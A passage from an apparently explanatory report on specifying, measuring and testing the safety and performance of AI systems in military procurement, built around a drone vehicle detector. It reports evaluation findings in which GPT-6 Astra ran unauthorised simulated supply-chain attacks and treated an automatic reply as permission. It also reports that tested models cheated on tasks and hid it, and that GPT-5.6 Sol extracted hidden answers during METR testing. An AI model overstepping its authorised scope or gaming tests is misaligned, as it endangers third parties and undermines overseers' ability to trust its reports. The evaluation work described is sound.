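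The comparison then depends on how the software fails. If it stops visibly, the analysts take over and F is high. If it fails silently and the analysts assume a road is empty because the software marked nothing on it, F may be close to zero. When a failure endangers the army's own soldiers, as with the Patriot, F can be negative, and the more dependable system is better by a wider margin. The army can estimate F before it writes the requirement by having its analysts work through footage with the software switched off, and then with software that has silently failed.

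Even the better dependability figure is low by the standards of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a common scale for protective functions, such as an emergency shutdown. The lowest level allows a function to fail in 1 to 10 of every 100 cases when it is needed, and the highest in fewer than 1 in 10,000. A dependability of 0.97 would correspond to the lowest level, and 0.80 to none. The scale doesn't apply directly to a detector, but the comparison shows that a system with a respectable effectiveness score can still have a failure rate that would be unacceptable elsewhere.

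### Harm that the formula leaves out

Labelling a civilian vehicle as military does not count as a failure in this formula, because the software has kept running and may have found every tank. The people in the vehicle may be killed, but the error harms the army only if analysts waste time on it, allies or the public react, or commanders withdraw the system.

Suppose the army can run the same detector with either of two settings.

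| Setting | Effectiveness | Civilian vehicles labelled military, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.74 | 20 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 2 |

If the army considers only effectiveness, it chooses the permissive setting. It could account for harm to others by subtracting a penalty for each mislabelled vehicle per 10,000. The strict setting scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.002, because avoiding 18 errors then outweighs losing 0.04 in effectiveness. Somebody in the army has to choose and defend that penalty, which means deciding how much effectiveness to give up to reduce the danger to bystanders. A limit of 1 error in 1,000 rules out the permissive setting without a penalty, but somebody still has to justify the limit, and it treats 2 errors per 10,000 the same as 9.

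JSP 376 contains a limit of this kind, even though the MOD treats safety as part of performance. Programme managers may rank safety requirements alongside others and trade them off, but the remaining risk must be both "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and tolerable. For a risk to be ALARP, the programme must take every measure that would reduce it, except those whose expense, delay or loss of operational effect would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. A risk is tolerable only if wider society is willing to accept it. A risk that nobody knows how to reduce further may be ALARP but still intolerable. Managers cannot trade away legal requirements without an exemption.

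The tolerability test brings outsiders into the decision, but in the drone purchase the people most at risk live in another country, and nobody is likely to consult them. Khlaaf and Myers West want public bodies to decide explicitly whom they owe safety to, and whether human rights law or the law of armed conflict sets the standard. If an army's requirement doesn't settle these questions, whoever adjusts the detector's settings will end up deciding them.

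The two meanings of capability cause a further problem. "Safety is part of capability" is a reasonable claim about military capability, but if a reader takes it as a claim about model capability, it seems to imply that a model with higher test scores must be safer. Khlaaf and Myers West warn against mixing the two, and object to AI companies offering general capability evaluations instead of analyzing the hazards of a particular use. A requirement can avoid the problem by naming the quantity to be measured, such as "military vehicles found per shift by an analyst using the system".

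### Whether safety work costs performance

Whether safety is treated as part of capability or as a limit on it would matter little if safer models were always better at their tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) combined language models' results on standard capability tests into one score per model, then checked across dozens of models how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Scores on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics largely rose with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models rated as less safe because they had more of that knowledge. Scores on other safety tests had little relation to capability.

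Developers have replaced those models several times, and a correlation across models cannot show whether work on safety helps or hinders performance in any one of them. Still, the variation between safety properties corresponds, in the small model of supplier effort, to an interaction that is positive for some kinds of safety work and negative for others. Rabanser and colleagues later found that each provider's most capable model broke the fewest rules in simulated customer service.

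The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported an unfavourable result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. The researchers asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so no real systems were harmed. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

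GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack, for example by slipping malicious code into a public project, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

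GPT-6 Astra, which made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, was also much better at hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The safeguards were again off, and the network had no human defenders.

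These results cover a few models from one company. AISI's main reservation about the attack figures is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. OpenAI disagrees about the direction of change and considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned with its developers' intentions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both findings may be correct, since a model can stay within limits in ordinary programming and break them when given a hacking exercise. A buyer would have to test the model in a setting close to the one where it will be used.

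A model that oversteps its limits can also distort its performance score. AISI calls it "cheating" when a model pursues a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. Cheating may cause harm when the model is in use, and during an evaluation it may make a model appear to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. A buyer who monitors for cheating therefore learns about the model's safety and measures its performance more accurately.

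Safety measures can reduce performance too. Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests often refuse harmless ones that look similar. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models reason less accurately. Both studies used models that are now old, so the loss may be larger or smaller today.

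How much a safety requirement reduces a vehicle detector's ability to find targets depends on how much time the supplier has. Suppose the software finds 94 of every 100 military vehicles and mislabels 20 of every 10,000 civilian ones. The supplier can raise the confidence threshold for applying a label in minutes, after which the software may find 88 and mislabel 2. If the supplier instead spends months collecting footage of the civilian vehicles that confuse the software and retraining it, it may find 92 and mislabel 2. An army that adds a safety requirement a month before delivery will probably get the higher threshold, and may conclude that safety requires a large loss of capability.

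### Delay and risk compensation

Taking months over safety has a military downside, because soldiers go without the system in the meantime. The Pentagon argued in a memorandum of January 2026 that moving too slowly is the greater risk. In its guidance for equipment teams, ASEMS's *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), the MOD recognises that if a system has a defensive role, failing to act under attack may itself be a hazard. The system's safety targets then have to cover both wrongful action and inaction, and where the two conflict, the team has to agree on a reasonable balance.

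The army can estimate how a delay would affect the number of vehicles it finds. Suppose its analysts find 50 military vehicles in 100 by themselves and 74 with the software. The army could use the software for the next 60 months, or spend the first six improving it while analysts work without it. To make up for the vehicles missed during the delay, analysts would have to find about 77 in 100 with the improved version, which seems achievable. If the army expects to need the software for only the next 12 months, they would have to find 98, which is probably not achievable. The case for fielding a system early is therefore much stronger in a war than in peacetime.

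But this sum counts only the vehicles found. During the six months, the unimproved software would also mislabel civilian vehicles, and the people in them would gain nothing from an early start. Urgency can justify accepting more risk to the army's own equipment and, within limits, to its own soldiers, who gain from having the software sooner. It is a poorer reason for raising the risk to others. The MOD already lets programmes count time and operational effects when they decide whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, so they can consider urgency without setting the rules aside. However, they can leave a measure out because of delay only if the effects of that delay are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

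Better safety can also lead people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. In a simple model, the army uses its detector for u hundred hours a month, and the detector makes q dangerous errors per hundred hours. The army's benefit from use is 10u − u²/2, and it counts each dangerous error as a loss of 1. It does best by choosing u = 10 − q, which results in q·(10 − q) dangerous errors a month.

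| Dangerous errors per hundred hours | Hundreds of hours of use | Total dangerous errors | Army's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 40.5 |

When the error rate falls from 8 to 4, the army triples its use of the system and total errors rise from 16 to 24. The army gains from every improvement, but people in civilian vehicles are at first worse off, and a second halving only brings total errors back to 16. The effect depends on how strongly use responds to risk. If the number of patrols is fixed, halving the error rate halves the errors.

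Competition can produce a similar result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose work includes *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), study formal models in which rivals choose between safety and performance. When safety takes fewer resources, a rival can use the resources it saves to go faster, and the total risk may rise. These results are theoretical and don't establish that armies behave this way. But they give a buyer reason to monitor how much it uses a system after making it safer, since a limit on errors per vehicle doesn't limit how many vehicles the software will judge.

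### Three ways to write the requirement

ASEMS guidance describes safety as "a constraint that adds quality to the required capability", which is compatible with both views. Whoever writes a requirement still has to choose a wording.

| Form | Possible wording in the drone purchase |
|---|---|
| Safety inside the performance measure | An analyst using the system finds at least 80 of 100 military vehicles over a full shift, with breakdowns and time spent on false labels included |
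| A separate limit | In each listed region and season, at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 receives the label "military" |
| A limit with a duty to go further | The same limit, and the supplier also takes each listed measure to reduce errors below it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |

Putting safety inside the performance measure suits failures that harm the army itself and occur often enough to show up in a trial, such as crashes and false alarms. The supplier can then choose the best mix of detection and dependability, and usually knows better than the army what each costs to provide. The trial has to include real analysts and silent failures, or the army will learn little about what happens when the software goes wrong.

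Where other people bear the harm, or the law forbids it, the army needs a separate limit. According to ASEMS, only the MOD can decide what risk it will tolerate in exchange for a military capability, and contractors cannot decide for it. The army should therefore publish the limit rather than invite suppliers to propose one. The limit also has to allow for other sources of danger, so if the same civilians face risks from several systems, each system can have only part of the total allowed risk. Once the software is in use, the army may need to cap the number of attacks that rely on the software's labels, because more use can cancel out a lower error rate.

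ASEMS warns that a programme usually cannot demonstrate that it has met a numerical safety target, even over its whole lifetime. The target is a baseline for the argument that the system is safe, so the requirement must also specify the evidence suppliers have to provide.

A duty to go beyond the limit makes sense when the army is unsure where the limit should be and suspects that further improvements are cheap. The army also needs staff who can judge whether a supplier's objections about cost are reasonable. The MOD advises programme leaders against using "ALARP and Tolerable" as the objective measure of a requirement, because users make that judgement later, from the whole safety argument. A contract that only demanded risk "as low as reasonably practicable" would give the supplier nothing definite to build and the army nothing definite to test. The contract can avoid this by naming the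 measures required, such as retraining the software on every type of vehicle it has confused.

If the software watches a road for a convoy, the army also needs a limit on missed military vehicles, since its own soldiers depend on the warning. A detector with a strict setting may meet the limit on mislabelling but miss too many military vehicles. If no bid can meet both limits, the army can restrict the software to conditions such as daylight and roads for which it has good footage before it relaxes either limit.

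## Choosing measures of performance, reliability and safety

To apply limits on mislabelled civilian vehicles and missed military ones, the army has to count both kinds of error. It must choose which footage to use, what to divide each count by and how to treat doubtful cases. Each choice can change which system looks better.

### Two systems on the same footage

Suppose the army's test footage shows 10,000 vehicles, 500 of them military. System 1 finds 95% of the military vehicles and labels 2% of the civilian ones as military. System 2 finds 88% of the military vehicles and mislabels 0.2% of the civilian ones.

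| Measure | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found, of 500 | 475 | 440 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled military, of 9,500 | 190 | 19 |
| Detection rate (share of military vehicles found) | 95% | 88% |
| Precision (share of "military" labels that are correct) | 71.4% | 95.9% |
| Overall accuracy (share of all vehicles judged correctly) | 97.9% | 99.2% |

System 1 has the higher detection rate, and System 2 has the higher precision and accuracy. The detection rate does not count civilian vehicles, so software that labelled every vehicle as military would score 100%. Accuracy is also misleading, because software that labelled no vehicles as military would be right about all 9,500 civilian vehicles and score 95%, only about four points below System 2.

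An analyst needs to know the precision to decide how far to trust a label. With System 1, more than one label in four is wrong. But precision depends on the mix of traffic. If 50 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, System 1's precision falls to 19% and System 2's to 69%. If half are military, both exceed 97%. A supplier that tests its software on footage of a military depot can honestly report 98% precision, but on an ordinary road four in five of the same software's "military" labels may be wrong. The army should therefore ask for the detection and mislabelling rates and work out the precision for the roads it will watch.

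Neither system meets the limit of 1 mislabelled civilian vehicle in 1,000, which allows nine errors here. If the army had to choose anyway, it could count each mislabelled civilian vehicle as k missed military ones. System 1's total loss is then 25 + 190k and System 2's is 60 + 19k, and the two are equal when k is about 0.2. System 2 is better unless the army thinks mislabelling a civilian vehicle is less than about a fifth as bad as missing a military one, so people who disagree widely about k can still agree on the choice.

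### Moving the decision threshold

A supplier can reduce wrong labels by raising the threshold, the confidence score that a vehicle needs to be labelled "military", but the system will then miss more military vehicles. The figures for the two systems show their performance only at the thresholds their suppliers chose, so the army should compare the systems at thresholds that give them equal error counts.

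| Civilian vehicles labelled military, of 9,500 | Found by System 1, of 500 | Found by System 2, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 475 | 462 |
| 19 | 445 | 440 |
| 9 | 428 | 434 |

In this invented case, System 1 detects better at 190 errors and at 19, but System 2 detects better at the army's limit. The army can find this out only if suppliers provide confidence scores as well as labels. It should also fix each threshold before the final test, because a threshold chosen afterwards will be fitted to the test footage.

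Engineers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen military vehicle gets a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian one. Much of that area comes from thresholds no army should use, at which the software would mislabel a tenth or a third of all civilian vehicles as military. It is better to rank systems by their detection rate at the permitted number of errors.

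The army can also derive a threshold from the harm it wants to avoid. If a vehicle is military with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)·C from labelling it and p·M from leaving it unlabelled, where C is the harm of a wrong label and M is the harm of a miss. Labelling has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + M). If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 0.95.

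This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.95 are military. If only 80 are, wrong labels at that score are four times as common as the army intended. Calibration can fail when the army moves the software from a busy front line to a road with few military vehicles, so the army has to check calibration on footage with a realistic mix of military and civilian vehicles.

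### Averages and the cases they hide

System 2's 19 errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose 200 of the civilian vehicles are tractors and other farm machines, and 12 of the errors involve them. System 2 then mislabels 6% of farm vehicles and fewer than 0.1% of all others. If System 1's errors are spread evenly, it mislabels about four farm vehicles, or 2%. A farmer would be safer with System 1, although it makes ten times as many errors overall.

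The army can report results separately for each type of vehicle, region, season and time of day, and judge a system by its result in the worst group. This protects people affected by poor results that an average would hide. But a small group can look bad by chance, so the army needs enough examples of each. Suppliers also get no credit for improving results in other groups. The army could set a limit for every group and use an average to rank the systems that meet it.

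Combinations matter too, because a detector may do well on ambulances and well in snow but badly on white ambulances in snow. The army cannot test every combination, so it should choose groups according to where people could get hurt and name them before it sees any results. Otherwise a supplier can pick groups on which its software does well, and a critic can keep searching for one on which it does very badly.

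Averaging over severity causes a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score for AI agents as

1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches),

where a breach counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on how harmful it is. An agent that commits minor breaches in 20% of tasks scores 0.95. So does an agent that commits the most serious kind in 5% of tasks. A buyer who might tolerate the minor breaches but not the serious ones needs to see both parts of the calculation.

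### Measuring repeated success

Software that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43) and a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding in at least one. A supplier that reports the best of eight attempts and a buyer who needs eight successes in a row can therefore describe the same product very differently.

If software has a 90% chance of success on every run and failures are independent, eight runs of a task will all succeed 43% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, eight runs of a randomly chosen task will all succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate is 90% in both cases, but in the second a user can learn which tasks not to give the software. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by running each task several times, finding its success rate p, and averaging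 (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04.

This consistency measure is one of 12 in their study, which tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant problems that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, the simulated customer-service job. The researchers repeated every task, reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats, for instance by renaming fields. They divided accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy to get a robustness score. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

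Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Many were sensitive to wording, and some lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when only the phrasing of the instruction changed. Recent models were better calibrated on average, but on GAIA their confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would often have checked correct answers and missed wrong ones.

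The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one surrounding program for each. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Because the robustness score is a ratio, an agent that solves 20% of tasks under all conditions gets a perfect score. A buyer therefore has to set a minimum performance level too.

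The army can adapt the same ideas to its detector.

| Property | What Rabanser and colleagues did with agents | What the army could do with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Film the same vehicles on several passes and count how many always get the same label |
| Robustness | Compared accuracy with and without faults and rewording | Divide the detection rate in haze or compressed video by the rate in clear footage |
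| Predictability | Compared stated confidence with actual success | Check how many vehicles with a score of 0.95 are military |

The army may learn very little from running a detector again on identical footage, because many detectors always return the same answer for the same image. New passes over the same road are more informative. If System 2's errors were independent, a civilian van that passed the drone eight times would have a 1.6% chance of getting at least one military label. If the errors come from the shape of particular vans, most vans will never get one and a few may get one on every pass. Having an analyst check the label might protect the people in those few vans, but a second look by the same software would not.

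How much reliability a buyer needs depends on who or what acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If an army wrote its reliability requirement for a detector used by analysts, it needs a new one before connecting that detector to an autonomous drone.

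### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the property the buyer cares about. A test called "civilian safety" has little construct validity if it contains only saloon cars in sunshine, even if the army marks every answer correctly.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the property that the benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest had little help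 in judging whether a difference in scores was due to chance. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, and a buyer's own tests may be better or worse.

Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with each other. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the rankings.

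Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models in different orders. Two buyers could therefore choose different models because they used different tests, while both believing they had measured the same property. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, as tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as tests of the same one. Tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than tests that shared a subject.

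BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on its accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Developers of commercial models often publish this score as their only bias result, so a buyer who relies on suppliers' documents may mistake a measure of reasoning for a measure of bias.

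Two benchmarks may agree only weakly because they define bias differently, even if both measure it well. Desai and colleagues treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. The army could do so by running about ten detectors, including old and freely available ones, on two separate collections of civilian vehicles. If the rankings differ, its engineers should find out why before using the score to award a contract. If the "safety" test ranks the detectors in the same order as the detection test, the army needs a different safety test. Two or three bids are too few for such a comparison, so the army has to make it before the bids arrive.

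### Leaked items, faulty grading and test software

Even a well-designed test is unreliable if suppliers have already seen the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the tasks were in a model's training data. Suppose a third of the army's test footage is on the internet, and a detector trained on it finds 99 of 100 military vehicles in those clips but only 85 of 100 in the rest. It scores almost 90% overall, ahead of System 2, which finds 88% in both sets of clips. The army can detect this problem by filming the same roads again and comparing the detector's results on the old and new footage.

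Faulty grading also distorts scores, especially those of good systems. Suppose the people who prepared the army's footage wrongly marked 20 military vehicles as civilian. System 2 correctly labels 18 of them as military, but the grader counts those as errors, so its error count rises from 19 to 37. System 1 correctly labels 19 of them, and its count rises from 190 to 209. System 2's apparent error rate almost doubles, while System 1's rises by a tenth. The army therefore has to check its answer key more carefully when the errors it wants to measure are rarer.

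Published tests often contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24. On the corrected set, accuracy was significantly higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better, since the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

How a measure treats cheating can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

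| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, and counting it as success rewards work that nobody wanted. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

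A buyer usually wants the job done within the rules, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure and report its rate separately. This scoring rule should be set before anyone sees the scores. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a low rate under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, also affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats all developers alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that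 OpenAI designed for its models. That run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 with the Standard harness.

With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% score circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had published that comparison itself. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the Standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a large gap. OpenAI had already objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

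ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model does with its developer's own tools. A buyer purchases a complete product and wants to know how it will perform in use, which favours testing it with the supplier's own tools. The army could let each supplier run its whole product, including any software that tracks a vehicle from frame to frame, as long as every supplier gets the same footage, the same time and the same computer that the drone unit will have.

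### Tests that buyers run themselves

METR's evaluation also shows why a buyer may want its own tests. OpenAI gave METR access under a confidentiality agreement and reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

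In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks in a call named MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness should work with any supplier's system and on classified networks, simulate poor connections, and launch automated attacks on the model under test. Bidders for the benchmark work must explain how they will prevent gaming of the benchmarks.

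The harness should let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. This comparison would give the army the baseline it needs for the drone purchase. It might also show that analysts find more vehicles per shift with System 2 than with System 1, because they waste less time on false labels. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that DIU also wants to establish what counts as a good score and to avoid systematically favouring particular suppliers or designs. The ARC Prize results suggest that avoiding such favouritism will be difficult, because a common interface can itself put some products at a disadvantage.

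Neither article mentions a measure of harm to people outside the military, but the government will define the criteria and could add one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* shows the need for one, arguing that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Responses to the DIU call were due on 24 March 2026, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner.

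The Defence AI Centre developed Britain's AI Model Arena with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, after the Royal Navy and Advai had tested several suppliers' models side by side. The centre says that the Arena will ultimately deliver "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. Its announcement includes no evidence for this, and the fuller tests before deployment would be unnecessary if the Arena could already do it.

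The Ministry of Defence planned to run the first stage of its current contest for military object detection from 16 September to 11 October 2026. Suppliers that progress then work with military users on increasingly representative data until 30 October, and a third stage follows in early 2027. The ministry did not publish its metrics in the tender notice, but promised to explain the first dataset and the evaluation approach at a session for suppliers. It is therefore unclear from the notice how heavily, if at all, the ministry will penalise a supplier for mislabelling a civilian vehicle.

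Suppliers also get feedback on how their models performed, which helps them both fix real weaknesses and tune their models to the test. The ministry can tell the two apart if it uses new footage at each stage, because a model that has really improved should also do better on scenes its supplier got no feedback on.

For US civilian agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models before buying them. It already offers head-to-head comparisons and lets agencies measure bias, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*.

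NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans to develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in users' real work. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, also mentions reliability. CAISI and GSA also intend to write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and build tools to measure performance afterwards. They gave no dates for either when they announced the agreement in March 2026.

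Users and their work change after a purchase. Measuring performance after deployment would help with this problem, which the Arena and the DIU harness address less directly. But NIST's announcement does not mention harm to people who never use the system. An agency that buys software to screen benefit claims could find it fast, secure and popular with staff, and still need its own count of eligible people who were wrongly rejected.

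### Trying out a measure before adopting it

The army can test a measure in a few weeks, before it publishes the tender. It needs some footage, a handful of existing detectors and engineers who have no stake in the result.

1. Write down the harm or benefit that the number stands for, the decision it will inform, and what it leaves out. If the property has several parts, such as missed vehicles and mislabelled ones, give each its own number.
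2. Score some absurd systems, such as software that labels nothing and software that labels everything. Drop any measure that ranks one of them close to a serious product, as overall accuracy does.
3. Damage a detector on purpose, for example by removing farm vehicles from its training data, and check that the score falls. If it doesn't, the test footage is missing something.
4. Have two people label a sample of the footage independently, and settle every disagreement. Do the same for each "error" that a good detector makes, because some of these will be mistakes in the answer key.
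5. Give an engineer a week to raise the score without making the software more useful. Close the gaps this reveals, or use the measure only for information.
6. Recalculate the ranking with another threshold, another mix of traffic, another harness and another rule for cheating. If the winner changes, decide which version matches the intended use and record the reason.
7. Compare the measure with a second test of the same property and with a test of a different one. Then fix the scoring rules, keep the final footage away from all suppliers, and set a date for replacing it.

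## Deciding how much testing is enough

Once the army has chosen its measures, it has to decide how many vehicles to include in the final test footage. A few hundred are enough to estimate how often the software finds military vehicles, but a convincing test of rare mislabelling may take hundreds of thousands.

### Counting the trials

If the software finds a share d of the n military vehicles in a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(d(1 − d)/n). To estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within 3 points, the army therefore needs

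n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 military vehicles.

For mislabelling, the army hopes to see no errors at all, and it needs to know what a clean result proves. Suppose the software mislabels each civilian vehicle with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of judging n vehicles without an error is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the army can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

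(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported operations without complications. After 60 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 5%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that if none of n patients suffers a side effect, three of the next n quite possibly will.

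To show that the software mislabels fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, the army has to test it on 2,995 civilian vehicles without an error. On a road with 300 civilian vehicles an hour, that is about 10 hours of footage. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 vehicles, or 1,000 hours of footage, and somebody has to establish what each vehicle really was.

If the software makes one error, the army needs about 4,750 vehicles to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. The army has to decide before the test how many errors to allow. If it planned a test of 2,995 vehicles, saw an error and then extended the test to 4,750, software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have two chances to pass, and would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

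Allowing no errors keeps the test short, but many good systems will fail it. The table shows how often software that mislabels 2 civilian vehicles in 10,000, one-fifth of the limit, would pass. In every row, software exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Civilian vehicles needed | Chance that the better software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
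| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

The army's requirement applies the limit in each listed region and season, so two regions and four seasons require eight tests. If the army allowed no errors, the better software would pass all eight less than 1% of the time. Allowing three errors in each test raises this to about 55%, but the army then needs about 62,000 vehicles instead of 24,000.

The upper limit is a poor way to rank bids. Suppose one supplier tests its system on 3,000 civilian vehicles, another tests on 300, and neither finds an error. The upper limits on their error rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but nothing suggests that the second system makes ten times as many errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent. The army can avoid the problem by testing both systems on the same footage.

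### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft controls may have to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that one copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant and that the test reproduces real operating conditions. If the chance changes during a flight, engineers need even more testing.

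Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate, which had fallen with each correction. On that trend, its programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

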